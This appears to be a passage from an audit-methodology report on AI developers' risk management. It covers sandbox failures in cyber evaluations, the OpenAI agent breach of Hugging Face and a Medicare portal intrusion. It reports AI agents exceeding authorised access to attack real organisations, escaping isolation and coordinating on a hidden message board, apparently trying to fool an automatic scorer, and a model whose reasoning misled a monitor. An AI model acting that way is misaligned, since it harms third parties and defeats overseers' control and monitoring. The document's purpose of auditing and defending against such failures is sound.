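Outside evaluators therefore belong on the list of routes. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. But evaluators are gaining deeper access. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews.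 An attacker who stole an account with that access could do far more damage than one who stole a key to a public model.

### Isolation of test environments

Developers test dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. In 2026, several developers found that some of their sandboxes had not been sealed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, built by the outside testing company Irregular, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model actually had access, and three models reached the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.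 The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

The exercises had few other defences:

| Control | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Assumed, but absent |
| Limits in the prompt on where the model could search | Absent |
| Filters that Anthropic uses on its public models | Switched off on purpose, to measure the models' full abilities |
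| Monitoring | For most evaluations, automated checks of a sample of transcripts after the runs |
| The model's own judgement | One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real |

Anthropic later acknowledged it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Irregular built that environment, while Anthropic supplied the prompt and ran its models without the filters. Anthropic says either company could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly, and that it is treating the repairs as its own responsibility. Each company could have assumed the other had checked, which can leave no one responsible for a control at the boundary between a developer and its supplier.

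The prompt made matters worse because its false statement about the environment gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a measure for managing risk can itself become a source of risk.

Anthropic first gave that as its main explanation but revised it in September. It now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself may have done so by luck, because it continued its attack in most of the reruns.

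The September report also added a fourth incident, from January. The July review had covered about 141,000 runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, but its search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them while collecting material for METR, which it has engaged to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. An auditor who had accepted the first list as complete would also have missed the fourth incident.

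Meta and Google had similar incidents. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular, and that the developers blamed a misconfiguration involving that company. Google's Gemini model reached three real companies during a test by Irregular in May. Again, everyone had wrongly assumed that the test was isolated. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reported that Irregular said the internet access was unintentional. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

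According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped itself each time. An auditor would record separately that the isolation failed and that the model limited the damage by stopping after it had entered real systems. Anthropic's reruns suggest that Google should repeat the scenario many times before treating the model's tendency to stop itself as a dependable safeguard.

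Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which the name of the fictional company matched a real web address. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The auditor needs to settle whether the fault was confined to one scenario, because withdrawing that scenario would then fix it, whereas a wider fault could affect every test that used the same setup. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* adds that Irregular's account didn't give the total number of incidents.

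Reading transcripts is a poor way to find this kind of fault. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of them, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Irregular adds that the harmful actions usually came hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary monitoring tools also flag the attacks a model is supposed to make. Trying once to open a web connection from inside the sandbox, however, would have exposed the fault in seconds.

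Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them too. An auditor can use these practices as criteria.

| Practice | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | A dated result for each evaluation | From inside the sandbox, try to reach an address that the auditor owns |
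| An attempt by the model to escape, under close human supervision | The report, with the versions of the model and the sandbox | Repeat it inside a second sandbox |
| A task that the model can solve within the rules | A worked solution | Have someone carry out the solution |
| Limits in the prompt, written as instructions | The prompts actually used | Compare them with the list of permitted targets |
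| A monitor that can end a run | The alert log | Stage a harmless breach and time the response |

The third practice exists because agents often look for other ways to finish a task that has no permitted solution. The escape attempt tests how strong the environment's isolation is, which the connection check can't do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first got out of a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

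Some tests need internet access. Irregular argues that a test without it may not resemble a real attack. But in a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it access. When a test has internet access, the auditor asks who approved the connection and checks that the monitor can stop a run before the model acts outside its permitted scope.

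### Layers that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the others. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses share one cause, such as an attack that several agents divide among themselves. That cause defeats all three layers at once in 2% of attacks. The other misses, 8% for each layer, still coincide only by chance:

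0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0205

About 205 in 10,000 attacks (2.05%) now get through, instead of 10. Improving each layer separately hardly helps. If the company halved each layer's independent misses from 8% to 4%, the total would fall only to 2.01%. Adding a fourth layer that also missed 10% of attacks, but was unaffected by the shared cause, would reduce the total to about 0.2%.

To look for shared causes of failure, the auditor lists the data, software, supplier, operators and assumptions that each layer depends on. Anything listed under two layers could be a shared cause. The auditor can then make that dependency fail in a test copy of the system and see which layers fail with it.

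A second method is to run the same 1,000 attacks against each of the three layers with the other two off. If every layer misses 100 and the misses are independent, about one attack should beat all three. If 20 do, the auditor reads those 20 and looks for what they have in common. Attacks that the first layer stops must still be run against the others, because otherwise the auditor can't tell how the layers' misses overlap.

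Some safeguards that look like separate layers are steps in a single process. In the ransomware case, reviewers see only the conversations that the filter flags, so they can't catch anything it misses. If the filter catches 90% of attacks and reviewers correctly handle 90% of those, the company stops 81%. Two independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99%.

Ziosi and colleagues group mitigations by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider ecosystem. Mitigations from different groups share fewer obvious parts, but they can still depend on the same assumption. In Anthropic's tests, the false belief that the sandbox was sealed weakened both the prompt, which was part of the system, and the model's judgement, which came from its training.

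Anthropic found another shared cause when it tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also convinced the monitor. The new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour. An auditor shouldn't count a model's judgement and a monitor that relies on the model's explanations as independent layers. One test is to give the monitor the record of actions without the reasoning and see whether its verdict changes.

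One supplier's mistakes can affect a whole industry. OpenAI also traced unintended internet access to a misconfigured test at Irregular, so the same supplier's tests had failed at four competing developers. A second supplier would reduce the risk of a shared fault, provided it didn't reuse the first one's environments.

### Joins between components and suppliers

Each part of a system can pass its own test while the connection between two parts fails. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites analyses that found Boeing had deployed updated control software without adequate review and that pilots lacked training in countering the resulting errors. Aviation has dedicated audits for the points where components and suppliers meet. The paper lists four faults these audits look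 for, and all four have plausible counterparts in the ransomware case. The examples and tests are illustrations.

| Fault | What it could look like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sequencing | The model sends its answer before the filter has finished | Delay the filter and see whether the answer waits |
| Too little safety margin | When the filter is overloaded, conversations go through unchecked | Overload a test copy |
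| Missing warnings | The filter stops and nobody receives an alert | Switch it off in a test copy and time the response |
| Unexpected inputs | A partner's software sends text in a form that the filter can't read | Send harmless trigger requests through the partner's software |

Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that dealt with how parts of a system work together. About two-thirds of these proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Only about a quarter discussed outside suppliers' involvement. Three qualities are most specific to how parts work together: whether the parts are compatible, whether a process has everything it needs, and whether someone has clear authority over it. Each appeared in roughly a tenth of the documents or fewer.

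When audits did cover a general-purpose model inside another company's product, they usually assessed the model and the product separately, and the companies rarely traced the whole chain together. Many audits also lacked an independent auditor, because the people with enough access tended to be the developers. Davis and colleagues searched mostly academic databases and stopped in November 2024, so they may have missed later work and audits inside companies. Their results show how few published methods an auditor can borrow, but not how often AI systems fail where the model and the product connect.

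To find a control without an owner, the auditor can list every assumption that crosses the boundary between the developer and the supplier, such as "the sandbox has no internet access", and ask each company separately who checks it, when and how. If each names the other, nobody checks it. If both say they check it, the auditor asks each for its latest result. The contract should name one person on each side and give the developer's auditor access to the supplier's settings and logs. Without that access, the auditor can only report what the supplier says.

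The answers also have to stay current. Irregular says it normally checks whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one, but it missed the match in this case. New web addresses appear all the time, so it now recommends repeating the check before each run. Evaluations with Irregular typically took 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checks unless someone plans them in advance.

### How much evidence is enough

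A developer may rightly reply that no safeguard stops everything and that an auditor with enough time will always find a way through. Gipiškis and colleagues say much the same of safety engineering in general, which assumes that people make mistakes and never reaches absolute certainty. One successful attack in a test is therefore not enough to conclude that the safeguards have failed. The auditor needs to know whether the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance, after allowing for the uncertainty in the test.

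In the ransomware case, the company has to stop 80% of additional attacks if its best estimate of the model's success rate is right. Suppose independent testers try 50 new attacks on the released version, with the reviewers working as usual, and five succeed. The company has stopped 90% of the test attacks, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 80%. If six had succeeded, the auditor could not be that confident. If the model's success rate is really 8%, the top of the analysts' range, the company has to stop 93% of additional attacks. To show that with 95% confidence, the testers would need 42 attacks in a row without a success.

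These calculations assume that the test attacks resemble real ones, but criminals don't choose their methods at random. Once a group finds a method that works, it can use the method repeatedly and sell it to others. The report should also include how much time, skill and money the testers needed to find a repeatable way through. A block rate of 90% wouldn't show the committee that two specialists found one in 60 hours.

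The developer's argument is much weaker when a control is easy to check. Anyone with access to a sandbox can find out whether it has an open internet connection, even though nobody can prove that it has no undiscovered flaws. An auditor should expect proof before every run that there is no open connection, and a record of serious escape attempts to show how well the sandbox has been tested for other flaws. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may not hold for stronger models. The escape attempts therefore need to be repeated with each more capable model.

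The evidence should also be stronger where the company can't undo the harm, as when model weights are stolen. An auditor could reasonably ask for repeated exercises in which more than one outside team tries to steal the weights, and for an estimate of the harm a real theft would cause. If that harm would exceed the tolerance and the teams keep succeeding, the company has an unacceptable risk, even if its security is the best in the industry.

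## Testing monitoring, incident response and review

Risk management is a cycle only if what a company learns after one decision changes the next. Monitoring has to reveal a problem, someone has to act on it, and staff have to revise the risk register, the estimates or the thresholds. An auditor tests each step, because a company can notice problems and still repeat its mistakes.

In the invented ransomware case, staff installed the filter on 22 April, but it flagged nothing until 6 May. The incident file contains a single ticket. On 6 May an engineer noticed that the count of flagged conversations was still zero, corrected a setting and closed the ticket with the word "fixed". The repair was quick, but the fault had gone unnoticed for 14 days, and nobody revised the estimate of residual risk, which assumes that the filter always works.

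### Planting a test event

The most direct test is again to plant a harmless event and time the response. In the ransomware case, one test conversation a day would have exposed the silent filter by 23 April. The people who respond to alarms should not know about the test, but a senior manager should, so that nobody shuts down a product because of it.

The auditor records when the software raised the alert, when a person opened it, when it reached someone with the power to stop the activity, and when the activity stopped. Some test events should occur at inconvenient times, such as 3 a.m. on a public holiday. At least one should fit no existing category, to see whether anyone takes responsibility for it.

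Suppose staff respond to nine planted events in 20 minutes each and to the tenth after 50 hours. The median delay is 20 minutes and the average is about five hours, but the 50-hour delay is the most useful figure because an attacker needs only one slow response. Even if staff responded promptly to all ten events, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true prompt-response rate as low as 74% (0.05^(1/10)).

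The auditor also has to check that the systems being monitored can't switch off the monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A simple safeguard is a separate system that raises an alarm whenever the monitor stops reporting.

### Matching alerts with tickets and closures

A planted event tests the response on one day. To test a whole period, the auditor takes the full list of alerts from the monitoring software and matches it with the tickets that staff opened and closed. For one quarter, the ransomware company's records might show this:

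| Records | Number | Question for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | |
| Alerts without a ticket | 60 | Did anyone read them? |
| Tickets closed within a minute | 150 | What did the investigation consist of? |
| Tickets marked "fixed" with no change to any system | 10 | What did staff fix? |
| Confirmed incidents | 30 | |
| Confirmed incidents without an earlier alert | 12 | Who found them, and why did monitoring miss them? |

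Monitoring missed 12 of the 30 confirmed incidents, or 40%. The true share is probably higher, because the list can't include incidents that nobody found. The auditor should also read a random sample of the alerts that were closed quickly to see whether closing them was careless. Some quick closures are reasonable, because one faulty rule can produce a hundred identical false alarms.

Logs and alerts that nobody acts on are a familiar failure in other industries. iTnews' *Medibank allegedly missed EDR alerts before data breach* reports that, according to Australia's privacy regulator, the health insurer Medibank or its partners missed or did not act on security alerts in 2022. They allegedly had up to six weeks to act before the data theft became clear. Hollingworth (2024) puts the number of people affected at nearly 10 million.

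### Measuring delays: the Medicare portal

For each incident, the auditor separately calculates the delay from the event to its detection, from detection to escalation, and from detection to notifying anyone affected, because a single total would not show which part was slow.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

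| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gained access | 18 June | |
| OpenAI learned of it | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI told the Australian government | 10 September | 30 |
| Total | | 84 |

The June and August dates are in American time and the September date is in Australian time. If every date is converted to Australian time, the total is 83 days. The difference doesn't matter here, but it would if a law or contract set a deadline in hours, so an auditor should convert all times to one zone first.

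The 54 days are the time OpenAI took to detect the incident. It had a record of the event, but no monitor caught it at the time, and OpenAI found it only when it went back over billions of past agent runs. The Australian government didn't notice the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

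The other 30 days were the delay in notification, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false report would waste the recipient's time, but a company can send a short warning first and the details later. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the breach. An auditor would want to know whether he had heard of it by then, because if he hadn't, escalation inside the company had also failed.

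OpenAI sent its warning, described as a "security vulnerability", to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The auditor should therefore count a notification as complete only when a person who can act on it has replied.

### Following an incident back through the cycle

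After the repair, the auditor checks what changed in the earlier stages. Each incident should lead to a new or amended register entry, a fresh estimate, and a decision on whether the thresholds and mitigations are still strong enough. "No change needed" is acceptable if the developer gives a reason.

In the ransomware case, the analysts should have allowed for downtime after the filter went silent. If the filter fails for 14 days in a year, it works 96% of the time. Even with punctual reviewers, the company would then stop about 87% of additional attacks instead of 90%, leaving 0.67 attacks a year instead of 0.5. That is still within the tolerance of one attack a year, so the company might keep the same safeguards. But the committee should know that the margin is smaller before it approves another model.

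The auditor can also start from each change to the safety framework and look for the incident, test result or research that prompted it. If the developer published no reasons for a change, its internal records may contain them. If they don't, the auditor should report the missing explanation as a finding.

### Finding the stage that failed

To trace an incident to its source, the auditor asks the questions below and answers them from records that existed before it happened.

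| Question | Records | Stage at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Did the register list the risk? | Dated register, recorded exclusions | Identification, if it didn't |
| If so, did analysts misjudge its likelihood or severity? | Estimates, their ranges and the tests behind them | Analysis, or the model evaluations that supplied its evidence |
| If they judged it fairly, did someone with authority accept it knowingly? | Criteria in force, meeting papers, minutes | Evaluation, if nobody did |
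| If the company required a mitigation, did it operate? | Settings, logs, independent tests | Mitigation, if it didn't |
| Could a prompt response have prevented or reduced the harm? | Alerts, tickets, times | Monitoring and response, if it could have |

The auditor should keep looking after finding the first failure. At the ransomware company, three stages failed: the register had no entry for a filter that stops silently, the mitigation didn't operate, and monitoring took two weeks to reveal the fault.

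It is also possible that none did. If a company accepts a 10% yearly chance of a minor data leak, it should expect one about every ten years. A single leak doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, although three in three years would be strong evidence against it.

Auditors may identify the stage at which a failure occurred and still not know its cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of misbehaving agents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

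### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

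The main sources are OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the dates in this timeline come from OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal service that supplies software |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that service. An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
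| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service crashes, responders open a security incident and find that agents had taken control of it |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and create a new message board |
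| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

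Forty days passed between the first internet access through the shared service and the first security incident. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face. The alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, and staff discovered the link to Hugging Face while investigating it. They told Hugging Face the same day they found the link, compared with 30 days in the Medicare case. An auditor could ask why the times differed. One possible reason is that Hugging Face already knew about the attack and was looking for its source, whereas nobody in Australia was looking for one.

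The public record settles some of the stages better than others.

| Stage | What the public record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | OpenAI's controls targeted unauthorised network access, so it had recognised that risk. It called the coordination between agents unexpected | Whether any register listed coordination between isolated agents |
| Analysis | OpenAI set its controls according to its understanding of the threat at the time, which proved too optimistic | Whether anyone had estimated the likelihood of an escape |
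| Evaluation | OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board | Who approved it, under what rule and with what information |
| Mitigation | The isolation failed. The July repair blocked one route, and agents found another within two days | Little about whether it failed, more about how well OpenAI had tested it |
| Monitoring and response | Signs in May and June did not stop the activity. Monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Why the information did not reach the leaders |

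Mitigation and monitoring clearly failed. The handover between responders and leaders also failed, since the people who investigated the June alert identified the message board but the leaders who handled the July incident still didn't know about it. The evidence on evaluation is weaker. The on-call staff may have knowingly accepted the risk in June, or they may have had no rule for when to stop a test.

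In early July, OpenAI made repairs without adequately revising its risk assessment. Staff removed shared credentials, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the first message board. They had treated the crash as a security fault in one piece of software. When the tests resumed, there was still a wider risk that agents would look for any route out and help one another find it.

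The missed signs also mattered because a delay in monitoring can change the model itself, as well as give it more time to act. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained during the weeks when agents had the unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI also found that some training runs had rewarded agents for probing their environment in forbidden ways.

The test also contributed to the incident. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's earlier evaluations. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to check whether tasks have a permitted solution, and an auditor doing the same check would have had good reason to look at the unsolved tasks.

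The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' aim. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked, because the agents wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers might not stop agents that already have them and are trying to fool the scorer.

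### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes longer-term changes, including stronger isolation, training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken, and clearer rules on who can halt or restart a test. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

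For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, agents read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and the first steps to stop the test came 5 hours and 34 minutes after it. The new rule would have required a pause well before the agents read the secrets, if the system had classed the alert as severe and paged someone promptly.

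An auditor can test these changes by planting a severe alert at night, comparing the list of monitored runs with the company's computing records, and asking for the record of every restart. The auditor could also look for a new estimate of the likelihood of an escape. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response but doesn't include one.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring methods during the investigation by studying the same behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, OpenAI is judging them on behaviour it used to develop them. A better test would use a kind of escape that the monitors' developers haven't seen.

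### Allowing for hindsight

After an incident, earlier signs look more obvious than they were. Suppose 200 alerts in one month resembled the one on 27 June, and only one preceded serious harm. An investigator who reads only that alert will think the staff were careless. A rule to stop testing after every such alert would have interrupted 199 harmless tests, though it might still be worthwhile if the harm outweighed the disruption. OpenAI's public accounts don't include the number of similar alerts its staff received.

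To reduce hindsight bias, the auditor can mix the file on the real alert with files on other alerts from the same month, remove everything staff learned later, and ask experienced responders which tests they would have stopped. If few of them pick the test with the real alert, the company probably needs better rules or information more than better staff.

The case for an earlier response is strong even without hindsight. In May, an internal team saw agents break a plain rule for tests without internet access. By 27 June, responders also knew that agents were using a shared service to communicate and to move through the network. Nobody had to predict an attack by 700 agents to see in May that something was wrong. Not all specialists found the details of the incident predictable, and one of the independent investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" in a personal post on the blog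 Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on the early signals: the technical report concedes that they "could have" triggered an earlier response, and the shorter account says they "should have".

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about its safety. It claims that this broke unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large.

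International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google partly support this, but they don't show whether OpenAI's own safeguards were adequate. The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising misbehaving agents.

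*California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report in An ninh Thủ đô, says the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The larger figure counts cases that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. An auditor with access could test the allegation by comparing the two lists and asking why OpenAI left out each missing incident. Some may have been too minor to publish, or OpenAI may have discovered them later. Without a written disclosure policy, OpenAI will struggle to show that it followed a rule when deciding what to publish.

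### Near misses and unclear duties

A company may record only events that caused harm. On 8 May, four days before the first message, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI noticed and recorded this near miss at the time. The auditor can take a sample of blocked attempts from the logs and check whether each one appears in the incident records. If the company logs thousands of blocked attempts a day, it can count them by type and investigate new types and sudden increases.

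Notification can be late because nobody knows whose job it is. A company may have a security team that reports flaws, lawyers who deal with governments and a safety team that investigates its agents, and an agent that breaks into a government website concerns all three. In its August plan, OpenAI promised to settle who makes decisions about misbehaving agents, including who coordinates notices to affected parties. This suggests responsibility wasn't clear enough before, though OpenAI hasn't given that as the reason for the delay in Australia. When OpenAI published the plan, it had known about the Medicare breach for 15 days, and it took another 15 to send the email.

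To test whether the duty to notify victims is clear, the auditor gives several managers the same hypothetical incident and asks each one separately who must tell the victim, by when and through which channel. They should all name the same person. The auditor then checks whether that person has an up-to-date list of contacts and can send the notice without waiting for a launch or a public statement.

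### Staff reports as a test of the stage

Employees often notice a problem before monitoring software detects it. In the ransomware case, the security engineer's warning about the filter never reached the safety committee. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor can treat such reports like planted events, following each one to the person who could act on it and measuring how long it took to reach them.

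The auditor should start with past incidents and find out whether anyone raised the problem beforehand, whom they told, and what happened next. If staff had reported the problems behind eight of 20 incidents and managers acted on one report, the company has a problem with how it responds to reports. If nobody had reported any of the 20, employees may not have noticed the problems, or they may not trust the reporting channel. Confidential interviews can help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

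People who report problems also need protection. A reporting channel that runs through the head of product does little for someone with a complaint about a launch, so staff need a route to internal audit or the board. The auditor can read employment and departure agreements for terms that discourage people from speaking to regulators. The auditor can also check who can see a reporter's name, though in a team of four, removing the name may not hide who wrote the report.

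A written promise not to retaliate shows only design effectiveness. To test whether it works in practice, the auditor can compare what happened to people who raised concerns with what happened to similar colleagues. Suppose five of 12 reporters left within a year, when the usual rate is 15%. Chance alone would produce five or more departures only about 2% of the time. That is a good reason to read the reporters' performance reviews and interview those who left, though it doesn't prove retaliation, because people who already plan to leave may speak more freely.

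A low number of staff reports can be a worse sign than a high number. If reports increase after a company improves its reporting channel, staff may have become more willing to speak, and a manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason to discourage reports. With the board's approval, the auditor can submit a harmless test concern and see whether it receives a reply, an investigation and a recorded decision. The person handling it shouldn't know it is a test. The auditor should also check whether anyone tried to find out who sent it.

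## Grading the findings and stating how much assurance they give

An audit of the ransomware company would produce dozens of findings, from a missing signature to a filter whose alerts mostly go unread. The board needs to know which problems to fix first, and outsiders need to know how far they can trust the company's claims. The auditor therefore grades the findings, combines them into an opinion and explains how much evidence supports it.

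### One finding in full

This finding about the reviewers uses the invented figures from earlier stages.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The company's rule that reviewers read every flagged conversation within 24 hours |
| Condition | Over six months, reviewers opened 420 of 1,200 flagged conversations (35%) in time |
| Cause | Managers moved most of the reviewers to a product launch, and nobody had to approve the move |
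| Consequence | The company stops about 31.5% of additional attacks instead of 90%. About 3.4 a year remain, against a tolerance of one |
| Remedy | The head of security must approve any transfer of reviewers. Software suspends a flagged account after 24 hours if nobody has read the conversation |
| Re-test | On 15 February, using every conversation flagged in January and ten planted ones |

The remedy has to address the cause. If the auditor had written only that reviews were late, the company might have sent the remaining reviewers a reminder, and managers could have moved reviewers away again at the next launch.

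The auditor should set the pass mark for the re-test now. The company has to stop 80% of additional attacks, and the filter flags 90%, so reviewers must handle at least 89% of flagged attacks in time (0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89). If they handled 92% in time, the risk would be within the tolerance, but the company would still be breaking its rule that every flagged attack be handled in time. The auditor should report both facts.

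The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final. The auditor keeps the original draft and a list of changes, so that later readers can tell which changes corrected errors and which were concessions to the company.

### Grading by consequence and spread

The consequence is how much harm the gap could allow, and the spread is how many cases, models or teams it affects. An auditor might use three grades:

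| Grade | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The risk may now exceed the tolerance, or the gap could allow serious harm that nobody can undo | Restrict the activity until the company has fixed the gap |
| Major | A control failed repeatedly or in several places, but other controls keep the risk within the tolerance | Before the next release |
| Minor | The failure was isolated and affected no decision | An agreed date |

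The late reviews are critical because they leave the risk above the tolerance. A missing signature on one release record is minor if messages show that the right person approved the release. But a problem found in only one place can still be critical, such as an unprotected copy of the model's weights, because a thief needs only one copy.

The auditor should also look for findings with the same cause. At the ransomware company, a product manager reworded the test result in the system card, the head of product loosened the rule for accepting risk, and managers took reviewers away for a launch. Together these findings show that people responsible for launching products could override safety work at several stages. The auditor should report that as a separate critical finding, because the company could fix all three gaps and still leave those people able to create new ones.

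### Why an average misleads

Suppose the auditor of another invented developer scores each stage out of 100 and also follows two risks through the cycle.

| Stage | Score | Ransomware written by one user | Ransomware divided among several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 60 | In the register | Missing |
| Evidence about the model | 95 | Thorough tests | No test |
| Estimates | 90 | A range with sources | No estimate |
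| Acceptance | 90 | A decision under a fixed rule | No decision |
| Mitigation | 95 | A filter that stops 95% of test attacks | A filter that sees one conversation at a time |
| Monitoring | 80 | Alerts within an hour | No alert |

The average is a high 85 even though the developer has done nothing about the risk in the last column, because staff never put it in the register. Perfecting the other five stages would raise the average to 93 without reducing that risk. Giving identification more weight wouldn't solve the problem, because high scores at other stages could still make up for a low one there.

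Using the lowest score instead can be too harsh. Suppose analysts have a poor estimate of a model's success rate and can't tell whether it is 3.5% or 14%. At 14%, the ransomware company would face 26 additional attacks a year. If independent tests showed that its safeguards stopped 99% of them, about 0.26 would remain, so the poor estimate wouldn't change the decision.

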